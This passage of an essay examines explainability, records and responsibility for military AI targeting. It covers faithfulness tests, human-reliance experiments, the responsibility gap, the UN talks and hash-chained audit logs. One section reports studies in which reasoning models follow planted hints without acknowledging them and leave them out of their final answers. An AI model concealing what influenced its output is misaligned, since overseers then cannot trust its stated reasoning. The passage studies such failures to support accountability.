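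This scheme is workable and close to the view that records are enough, but one of Boothby's conditions does not fit it well. He writes that testers "must have a complete list of the factors" that can make an AI system perform wrongly, including bias, sycophancy, hacking and deception by the AI, and must test for all of them. Nobody can complete such a list for an opaque model, because nobody knows everything it relies on. Dirt roads, for example, would be on the list only if somebody had already thought of them. Taken literally, the condition requires much of what a demand for explanation would require.

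Boothby also asks whether human fallibility changes the answer. He thinks it is relevant, but that people can identify, understand and learn from a human decision-maker's errors, which may be impossible with AI. Kovite's students, who named Tide and never mentioned the word list, make this view of human error look optimistic. Boothby also raises two practical difficulties. First, when several linked systems contribute to one output, explaining each system may not explain their combined effect. Second, a legal requirement to explain every autonomous function would prohibit capabilities that partly exist already and that a state fighting for survival would pursue vigorously. The second point is a prediction about whether states would obey a strict rule, and it has little bearing on what the law means.

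Sullivan wants governments to make explainability a priority again. He complains that the US-led political declaration of November 2023 on military AI never mentions it, and commits states only to transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. NATO's revised strategy set no goals for explainability either. He suspects that this neglect is partly due to the success of generative AI and a belief that more accurate models are harder to explain. His prediction that the rush to field such systems will "inexorably lead to catastrophe" goes well beyond his evidence.

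Sullivan's argument has a more serious problem. He quotes a scholar who thinks people can't understand neural networks, however much mathematics they know. If this is right, research won't produce the explanations Sullivan asks for, and his argument becomes an argument for keeping the networks out of targeting.

### Justifying a decision to others

Nicholas Carroll (2026) makes an ethical version of the argument in The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence. The Australian Defence Force's ethics doctrine stresses that commanders must be able to justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the public. Carroll doubts that a commander can do this if she can't explain why an AI system concluded that a vehicle was hostile. He would like the screen to show which features contributed to the conclusion, such as movement patterns, radio emissions or recent locations, instead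 of "hostile with 95% confidence".

A commander without those features could still argue in her defence that the system had been right 97 times out of 100 in this valley and that a second source agreed with it. Doctors prescribe drugs on the strength of trials, sometimes without knowing how the drugs work, and most of us accept that. Her subordinates might accept her answer too. The relatives of the people in the truck would probably reply that she had justified using the system but had not explained why she attacked this truck. Whether she owes them more than a careful procedure is a moral question that research on neural networks won't answer.

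Carroll does not think opacity has to rule the systems out. He recommends research on explanations alongside human decisions, scrutiny of training data, and commanders who encourage their staff to question the machine. He concedes that the explanations may be imperfect.

### Whether the explanations are true

To reveal that a model relies on dirt roads, an explanation must accurately describe what happened inside the model. Researchers call such an explanation faithful.

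DARPA launched its explainable AI programme in 2016. Sullivan quotes its claim that such methods would be "essential" if future soldiers were to understand, appropriately trust and manage their machine partners. Many of the methods for images at the time produced saliency maps, like the heat map in the submarine example. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published in 2018 by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested such methods by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change drastically when that learning is erased. Some methods' maps did change, but others barely changed, so they could not have depended much on what the network had learned. An officer who saw the truck outlined in red might conclude that the model had relied on the truck, when the map mostly showed edges in the image.

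Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought. The truck model only returns a score, but a decision-support system that reads intelligence reports might well produce a chain of thought. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the usual tests of whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Researchers ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert errors into the reasoning, or reword it. They also replace it with meaningless filler, and if the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the reasoning.

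Another test is to plant a hint and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 openly available reasoning models, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 41,832 runs, models switched to the planted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, according to the study's main judge, another language model. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% by model, and larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often.

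| Hint pointing to the wrong answer | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears as the answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

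The second method counts certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and sends the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The main judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The two methods differ by more than 43 percentage points for the professor hint, so any single figure for faithfulness should be read with caution. The hints are also artificial and unusually explicit. Still, the main judge's lowest faithfulness rates are for social pressure, which is worrying in an organisation where a report may well say that the colonel thinks the truck is hostile.

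Young also compared the models' reasoning with the final answers that users see. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He interprets this as suppression, though a model may just write short answers. An officer who reads only the summary is likely to miss an influence mentioned in the reasoning, and investigators will find it only if somebody has saved the reasoning text.

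### What researchers can show about a single output

Even an honest-looking chain of thought may not show which of its steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's importance by cutting the text off before and after it, letting the model continue 50 times from each point, and comparing how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps look almost alike because in both the model questions whether it has made a mistake. The first had no effect, while the second, in which the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

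Other language models, asked to identify the important steps by reading the text, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed. A model trained to do this did reasonably well on responses with wrong final answers but poorly on responses with correct ones. If these results carry over to other tasks, a legal adviser who reads a system's rationale for a strike can't reliably tell which sentence in it was decisive.

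In many of Du's cases, the answer was nearly settled before the reasoning began. When the researchers switched on a small model's longer "thinking" mode, the share of responses that were likely to be correct from the first step rose from 24% to 61%, which accounted for most of the improvement. On easier problems, fewer responses contained any step that mattered. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), in which researchers insert errors into the reasoning to see whether they carry through to the answer, also links the text's causal role to task difficulty. So a routine identification may come with a fluent rationale that had little effect on it.

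The resampling method provides evidence about one output, which a general error rate cannot do. Like replay, it depends on good records. Even a text of 300 steps requires 15,000 continuations, far too many for an officer with half a minute. Du and colleagues worked with small models, mostly on mathematics. Their method identifies the step that changed the odds but doesn't show how the network computed it.

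Other researchers try to follow the computation itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced internal steps behind individual answers. By their own assessment, the method, which was still under development, gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Investigators could reasonably try it on a saved output, but an armed force could not rely on it to promise a commander an explanation of every identification.

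### Whether explanations improve decisions

A false explanation may do more harm than none. An officer who sees only a score of 0.91 knows that she doesn't know the reason for it, while one who reads "weapon mounted behind the cab" may stop looking. Kroll raises a version of this worry in warning about plausible explanations for wrong answers. Defenders of explanations can reply that even a rough one may expose a gross error. If a map highlights the road and not the truck, something is probably wrong, even if the map is only approximately faithful. A strange explanation is therefore a good reason to stop, though a sensible one is only a weak reason to go ahead.

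In experiments, people don't reliably use explanations to notice when an AI is wrong. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues recruited 320 people online to judge whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. Marusich works at the US Army's research laboratory. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three of the four groups also read an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

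Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that explanations improved accuracy among 240 people judging used-car prices, but mainly because participants agreed with the AI more. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, people who deferred to it more would usually score higher even if they caught no more of its errors. In targeting, a gain in average accuracy can hide serious harm, because the additional correct answers may identify enemy vehicles while the additional errors mistake families for targets.

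Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. People followed the advice more when the two agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. When the two conflicted, people's decisions didn't change. A screen showing that the camera and radar analyses agree might likewise reassure an officer without good reason.

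Some results are better for explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts, and finds that all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies with mixed results. In one, an explanation raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Elsewhere, explanations were associated with the most agreement with the AI and the best recovery from its errors. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong outputs in particular.

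The difference may be whether people can check what they read. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations prevented blind acceptance only when they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. "Gun mounted behind the cab" directs the officer to one spot in the picture, which she can check in two seconds, while "Movement pattern consistent with hostile forces" doesn't help her check the advice.

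A statement she can check may help even if it isn't faithful. If she looks and sees a gun, she has a reason of the kind Article 52 calls for, whatever the model relied on, and if she sees a water tank instead, she has caught the mistake. Faithfulness matters much more when she can't see for herself, or when engineers want to find a fault such as the dirt roads. Even looking for herself carries some risk, because someone told to look for a gun is more likely to see one. People also make this mistake without software prompting them, as the soldiers in Kovite's account did when they took a sickle for a gun.

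Some evidence also directly supports giving people reliability figures instead. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw a prediction's uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. In another study they cite, explanations gave no benefit beyond the prediction itself. None of the experiments described here tested trained officers using targeting software.

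### What evidence would settle the dispute

States and courts decide what "everything feasible" requires, so no experiment can establish it. A published Article 36 review that approved or rejected an opaque targeting system on test results alone would be good evidence of how at least one state reads the law. So would a military manual that stated whether verifying a target includes learning why the software selected it. A court might also have to rule on a commander who relied on an unexplained output and killed civilians. The same reading from several states would be much stronger evidence than a reading from one, but states seldom publish their weapons reviews.

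The technical question is easier to test. Researchers could train several vehicle models and deliberately teach some a bad shortcut, such as treating dirt roads as a sign of hostility. They would know the fault, so they could check whether an explanation method finds it. *Position* (2026) describes a suitable test for chains of thought, which is to change the factor presented as decisive and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For a vehicle model, researchers could replay the frame with the road edited out.

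Officers trained on the system would then judge the same footage under the same time limit. One group would see only the score, a second would also see the error rate for similar vehicles, and a third would see the score with an explanation. The researchers would count mistaken approvals and missed hostile vehicles separately, so that no group could do well by approving or refusing everything. If the third group approved fewer strikes on civilians than the second without missing more hostile vehicles, armed forces would have a strong reason to demand explanations for officers using the system. If the second group did as well as the third, explanations would still be useful to engineers looking for the dirt-road fault before anyone fields the model.

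## The case that some opaque systems should not be used at all

In the truck strike, an officer approved the attack. Suppose she instead launches a drone to patrol the road for an hour, and it finds, identifies and attacks vehicles without anyone's approval. Suppose also that the army has done everything that advocates of records and explanations want. It has tested the model on four thousand vehicles from the region, kept every frame, and bought a faithful explanation method. After the strike, the method shows that the model reacted to the water tank, which nobody had seen it do before. Investigators know what happened and have a good idea why, but they may still find no one who did anything wrong. Some philosophers think this is a reason not to use such weapons at all.

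### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), a paper about learning machines in general. He argued that we normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave, and its operator controls it by following the manual. But a machine that changes its own rules as it runs may do things neither could have predicted, and then it would be unfair to blame either. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines or face harms that our usual ideas of responsibility don't cover, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

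Robert Sparrow made a similar argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His first premise is that an army can fight justly only if we can fairly hold somebody responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks we owe even our enemies this much respect. He then considers each candidate for that responsibility and rejects them all.

If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. Sparrow also thinks that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less responsible its makers are for its choices, much as parents stop being responsible for their children's choices once the children grow up.

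The commander sent the weapon out, but her orders did not determine which target it would select. Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame her for a choice she could neither predict nor control. The army could declare her responsible anyway, but he doesn't think that would make blaming her fair.

The only remaining candidate is the machine, but to hold it responsible we would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow can't see how anyone could punish something that doesn't suffer. He concludes that nobody is responsible and that using the weapon is therefore unethical.

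Sparrow was writing about machines with much more autonomy than the truck drone, ones that act on something like reasons of their own. He accepted that people remain responsible for simpler weapons. Applying his argument to a trained image model is therefore a stretch, and doing so relies mostly on what he says about the commander, who can't foresee which vehicles the drone will attack.

### What records could change

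The programmers and the commander can excuse themselves by saying that they didn't know about the fault and couldn't control what the weapon did.

Good records can rule out the first excuse. If three crews had already complained about water tanks, or an audit had found that 58% of identifications of vehicles with tanks were wrong, the commander knew about the fault or should have. After the first strike on a family, the log shows the fault, so anyone who sends the same drone out again unchanged can't claim ignorance. The gap is therefore largest for the first mistake of each kind, provided somebody reads the log.

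Records are much less useful against the second excuse. Suppose the commander knows that 3% of the model's other identifications are wrong. She can expect about three mistakes in the next hundred attacks, but she can't use any record to identify those three in advance. Sparrow's defenders can say she doesn't control any of those killings. His critics can answer that she knowingly took the risk, as an artillery officer does.

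Artillery shells scatter around a point that the officer chose, so she knows roughly whom she is endangering, but the drone's mistakes occur wherever something on the road looks like a gun. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator of such a weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike. The commander can regain some control by limiting the drone to a short stretch of road, ten minutes and one attack, but she then loses much of the benefit of its autonomy.

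Matthias's version is also weaker if the army freezes the model after training, because the model then won't change its behaviour by learning on patrol. Engineers can run it on any picture before a mission and see what it returns. They can't test every picture it might encounter on the road, so it can still surprise them.

One response to the gap is to require "meaningful human control". According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and it still has no universally accepted definition. In an influential account from 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven require that people can trace what a system does to at least one person who understands its capabilities and her own responsibility for it. They call this condition "tracing", but good records alone don't satisfy it, because the army's file might name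 the official who approved the drone even though she might have understood almost nothing about it.

### What a court would have to prove

International law can hold individuals, their superiors and states responsible, and a complete log would be useful in each kind of case.

War crimes require a guilty mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who sincerely believed the family were fighters did not intentionally attack civilians, even if her mistake was careless. A complete log might let prosecutors prove that she had seen the children on another camera or read a message identifying the family. If she had instead ignored the 58% figure, they could prove that she took a serious risk. The Yugoslavia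 tribunal accepted in Galić (2003) that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule seems to require more. If nobody had a guilty mind, the log would only help the defence.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander answers for crimes by forces under her effective control. Prosecutors must show that she knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A log could prove which warnings reached her and what she did about them. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one because it has no intentions. Lawyers could propose treating the drone as a subordinate, but that would require a new legal rule, however complete the log is.

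State responsibility generally doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Under the articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, completed in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. If a drone kills a family, a good log makes attribution easy, because it would show whose drone it was, which unit launched it and under what orders. A breach is harder to prove. If the army took all feasible precautions and killed the family by mistake, the state may not have broken any rule, in which case it owes no reparation under these articles. The relatives would also struggle to bring a case, because national courts usually can't judge another state's military conduct. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes.

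In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes dealing with the remaining cases by making states liable for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, without victims having to prove fault. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Her model is the Industrial Revolution, when tort law developed in response to factories and railways injuring many people whom nobody had meant to hurt.

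The relatives would then need to prove what the drone did and whose it was, but not why the model marked the truck or who should have known better. An opaque model would not block their claim, but a missing log might, and the army that would have to pay is the one keeping the log. A tribunal could presume the state liable whenever it cannot produce its records. States would also have to create such a tribunal and agree on which mistakes count as serious violations when nobody was at fault. Compensation might persuade armies to use safer weapons, but a rich state might just treat it as a cost of war, and relatives who want a person held responsible for the deaths would still not get that.

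### Blaming the last person in the log

So far the worry has been that nobody is to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite risk, that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system is blamed despite having had little control over what happened. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

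One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve was closed, but it only showed that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators' errors.

In the original truck strike, the officer had half a minute to decide. The log accurately records that she approved the attack at 14:06, which makes her the obvious person to blame. It may not record who set the threshold, who bought the model or who decided that one officer should review sixty vehicles an hour. Adding more detail about her wouldn't help, because it would only document those thirty seconds more thoroughly.

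Records that cover enough people can also show that several of them share the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Video from inside the car showed the safety driver repeatedly looking down before the crash. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. But the federal crash investigators, who had the company's records as well as the car's, criticised both the driver and Uber, citing the company's risk assessments and its poor supervision of its drivers. An army that wants to avoid a moral crumple zone should therefore log the decisions that determine how much time and information the officer gets, and who made them.

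### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC also asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule that the others may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The draft under discussion lacked both rules.

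The second rule would make it unlawful for an autonomous drone to attack the pickup in the truck case, however accurate the drone's model was, because a pickup becomes a military target only through how somebody uses it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike.

The ban on unpredictable weapons covers weapons whose effects users can't predict, whether or not anyone can explain how they work. A landmine is easy to explain, but the person who lays it doesn't know who will step on it. An opaque model that only shoots down incoming missiles above an empty stretch of sea might have quite predictable effects. Opacity matters for the ICRC's test because it makes effects harder to predict, though testing or tight limits on use may make up for that in some cases. The other two rules depend on what the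 weapon attacks, so a weapon that breaks them would be unacceptable even if its decisions could be recorded and explained.

### The UN talks

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts drafted the elements of a possible instrument.

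The drafts define an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A model that only recommends targets to an officer is outside the definition. According to a UN transcript from September 2026, the group's Dutch chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

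The group changed its treatment of traceability between drafts. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, doesn't mention traceability, explainability or record-keeping. It bars the use of weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, and says states should provide testing, training and understandable interfaces. It also requires internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, but doesn't call for states to keep the data investigators would need. In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the group to restore a passage on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The July draft restored it in paragraph 39(c), which the ICRC describes as requiring all four.

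Another UN transcript shows that Mexico welcomed the terms because it thought they provided a basis for human control and accountability. Other delegations objected that the laws of war don't define them. In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the chair says he kept the disputed terms in the revised draft of 3 September and clarified what they require.

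The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes the session in which the chair presented it a week later. He mentioned a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, but he named neither traceability nor explainability. Austria complained that a few delegations had made major last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone. It is unclear from either statement whether the four terms survived. Türkiye had also stated for the record that, in its view, the report creates no new legal obligations and requires nobody to share source code or training data. On that reading, the report wouldn't give outside investigators access to the model even if it still mentioned traceability.

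On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”* reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it and that China abstained. According to the ICRC, the resolution called for negotiations on an instrument.

The review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules, but the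 United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. For now, only the existing laws of war bind states in this area, and the drafts' language on traceability adds no enforceable obligations.

### Responsibility for fielding the weapon

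Based on his argument about fielding decisions, Kroll would reply to the responsibility gap that somebody judged a drone with this model fit to hunt vehicles alone, and can answer for that judgment. Not knowing what a weapon will do is itself a reason not to field it. Careless officials may also face consequences short of a war crimes trial. American military law, for instance, punishes negligent dereliction of duty.

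This reply is convincing when the army was careless, but in the case of the patrolling drone the army was not careless. The officials can show that they tested the drone well, and a reasonable tester would have missed the fault. Kroll could say that the deaths were therefore an accident, like those caused by a bomb whose fin jams. Sparrow could answer that a drone that picks out and attacks a family is choosing targets, as the army built it to do, and that an army shouldn't hand over that choice if nobody will answer for it.

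Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject Sparrow's first premise in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They think the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, especially the risk to civilians. Engineers build bridges to a tolerance, and if a bridge fails within the tolerance society has accepted, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller think some autonomous weapons could meet a suitable standard, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate how companies design and make them.

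### A ban could cost lives

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, since they don't get angry and don't need to fire first to protect themselves. Russia similarly claims in the UN session that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, though it has an interest in avoiding restrictions.

Suppose crews make 80 mistaken attacks in every 1,000, and somebody is at fault in 20 of them. An opaque drone makes 30, and nobody is at fault in any of them. If states ban the drone, there will be 50 more mistaken attacks in every 1,000, and the victims' relatives will have someone to blame in 20 cases. That is a lot of extra harm to accept for the sake of accountability, and the people harmed didn't choose to accept it.

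A lower error rate is not enough to show that the drone saves civilians, because the drone might be so cheap that the army attacks more often. At the drone's 3% error rate, 4,000 attacks would produce 120 mistakes, more than the crews made.

Researchers could settle some of this. They could compare crews and drones on the same footage, including footage from regions new to both, and count the mistaken attacks. They could also check whether new kinds of mistake become rare as the log grows. If new kinds keep appearing, the commander's excuse that she couldn't have foreseen them will remain valid. Researchers could also find out whether armies ever punish the people who field bad systems. If armies don't, Kroll's reply is worth little to the victims.

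None of this would show how many extra deaths a society should accept so that someone can answer for each one. Sparrow holds that killing is acceptable only if someone can be held responsible for it, while Simpson and Müller consider responsibility less important than distributing risk fairly. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told states before the November conference that a machine should never have the power to decide who lives or dies. On his view, letting a drone select people as targets would be wrong even if it never made a mistake.

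## Can records show which system ran and what it was given?

An auditor sampling old identifications, a prosecutor proving what an officer saw and a family claiming compensation would all rely on the army's log. The log helps them only if it shows which system ran and what input it received, and if outsiders have some reason to believe it. Engineers know how to do most of this for an image model that doesn't change once it is on the drone, but it is much harder for a language model that a vendor hosts and updates.

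### One entry in the log

Suppose that a month after the first strike, the same unit attacks a second truck, which turns out to be carrying irrigation pipe. The model gave it a score of 0.83, only just above the threshold of 0.80. A useful log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 09:41:17 UTC |
| Sensor file | Digest 7c1e…a904 |
| Model | Digest e03b…51d7 |
| Software version | 4.2.1 |
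| Threshold | 0.80 |
| Score | 0.83 |
| Screen | Red box around the truck, the word "HOSTILE", no score, one camera view |
| Operator | Officer 2217 |
| Stated purpose | Identifying a target for attack |
| Action | Approved the strike at 09:41:48 |

A digest is a short string that a hash function calculates from a file. Changing one pixel of the frame produces a completely different digest, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to make two files with the same digest. If somebody later produces a frame and claims that the model received it, investigators can calculate its digest and compare it with the recorded one. They can't reconstruct the frame from its digest, so the army has to keep the frame as well.

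The record of what the screen showed may matter most to the officer. The score was borderline, but she saw only the word "HOSTILE". A log that included the score but not what she saw would make her look more careless than she was.

This entry doesn't show who chose the threshold of 0.80. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design that would record this, intended for banks and hospitals that use language models. Small programs called emitters add an entry whenever something changes, such as when a training run starts, a new version goes live or someone edits the model's instructions. The same log records people's decisions, including who approved a version or waived a rule, why, and any limits on the approval.

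In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the complaint arrives months later. Investigators filter the log by the chatbot's identifier and find which version was live, what instructions it had and who had approved it. With the second truck, investigators could use such a log to find out who set the threshold and whether that happened before or after the tests. An army could also require that an approval be logged before any system goes live.

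Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small software library to show that the design is practical, but they haven't studied whether developers or auditors would use it well. To protect privacy, their log of live use keeps digests of inputs and outputs and leaves the full content to separate records with tighter access. That would be a mistake in a targeting system, because if an army copied the log and neglected the separate records, nobody could run the model on the frame again. They also say that such a trail shows the order of events but doesn't establish what caused them.

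### Detecting later changes

After a bad strike, somebody may want to change the log. A hash chain makes this easier to detect, because the digest of each entry also depends on every entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i−1) is the digest stored with the previous entry, ‖ means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function.

In a toy version, each entry is a number, and its digest is found by multiplying the previous digest by 7, adding the entry and keeping the remainder after division by 97. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 83 and 45 give the digests 12, 70 and 50. Suppose somebody later changes the 83 to 79, to make it look as if the truck scored below the threshold and the officer approved the attack anyway. An auditor who recalculates the second digest gets 66, but the log has 70. If the forger has also replaced the 70 with 66, the second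 digest matches, but the auditor gets 22 for the third and the log has 50.

The toy function is easy to cheat, since an entry of 180 gives the same digest as 83. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two entries with the same digest.

A forger who controls the whole log can still recalculate every digest from the change onward, and the chain will look intact. To prevent this, somebody outside the unit has to hold a recent digest. The unit could send the latest one to an inspector every hour. A SHA-256 digest is only 64 characters long and would disclose nothing about the unit's operations. A forger could then change only the records made since the last delivery without being detected. Ojewale and colleagues suggest lodging digests with an outside timestamping service.

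They also say that an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but the chain alone is not enough. If someone deletes the last ten entries, the remaining chain has no mismatch in it. To detect the deletion, the auditor needs an outside copy of a digest from the deleted entries, or of the original number of entries.

Even with outside copies, the chain covers only what somebody put into it. If the crew flew for ten minutes with logging switched off, the remaining entries would still link up. To find missing entries, an auditor needs a record that the logging software doesn't control, such as the count of missiles in the store. If the unit has fired fourteen missiles and the log contains thirteen approvals, an entry is missing.

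The chain also preserves entries that were false when they were written. If somebody had lowered the threshold to 0.70 but the software kept recording 0.80, every digest would still be correct. The auditor might catch this by looking for identifications with scores such as 0.74, which a threshold of 0.80 should have blocked. It would be much harder to show that an officer had typed a false purpose.

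### Running the system again

If the army kept the model and the frame, investigators can replay the identification. They should run the frame unchanged first, because a result other than 0.83 means that something about the preserved system is different. Then they can mask parts of the picture and run it again. The results might look like this:

| Change to the frame | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83 |
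| Grey patch over the pipe | 0.41 |
| Grey patch of the same size over the road | 0.82 |
| Pipe replaced with a picture of an empty truck bed | 0.44 |

Without the pipe, the score falls far below the threshold, and the screen would have shown nothing instead of "hostile". The other two changes test whether the drop to 0.41 was a reaction to the grey rectangle covering the pipe, since the model may never have seen a truck with one on it. The rectangle probably didn't cause the drop, because a rectangle on the road hardly changes the score, and painting out the pipe without a rectangle lowers the score about as much as covering it does.

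This partly explains one output, and investigators can produce it months after the strike without having bought any explanation software. As with the water tank, it doesn't show how the model came to react this way, but they can repeat the test on fifty other logged trucks with pipes or ladders to see how common the problem is.

A score that doesn't fall is harder to interpret. If either the pipe or the dust behind the truck is enough to push the score over 0.80, masking only one of them will change little, and investigators who tried them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered. They would have to mask both together, and a picture with twenty objects has 190 pairs to try. A computer can do that in minutes, but it can't try every combination of objects in a busy street.

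### What prevents a replay

A replay requires the system as it was on the day, and many AI systems change.

A model that keeps learning in use changes with every update, so the army would have to save copies of it. An image model with 3.5 million parameters takes up about 14 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so saving a copy every minute for ten hours would take 8.4 gigabytes, which even a drone could store. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving a copy every minute isn't feasible. The easiest solution is to let models learn only between missions.

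If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor may update it overnight, and the officer's screen will look the same the next day. The log can still show what she asked and what the model returned, but nobody can rerun the earlier version if the vendor has deleted it. An army can avoid this by running its own copy or by requiring the vendor to keep every version it has served, but it has to arrange either before the strike.

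Some computations don't repeat exactly. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the log has to include the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. Even with the same seed, a chip that performs many additions at once may do them in a different order, and rounding can then change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds away each 0.4 and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101.

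For an image model the effect is usually tiny. A score of 0.83 will come out as 0.83 again, although a truck that scored 0.80001 might fall below the threshold. In a language model, one different word can change everything that follows. Investigators could rerun it 200 times and find that it recommends attacking the truck 140 times. They would learn a lot about its tendencies, but they couldn't reproduce the reasoning it wrote that morning.

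If a system retrieves documents, the log also has to include the text it retrieved, not just a note that it searched the database, because the documents can change. A decision-support system might read six intelligence reports at 09:40, and an analyst might correct one of them at noon. A rerun that afternoon would use the corrected report and could well give a harmless answer.

### Storage at the front line

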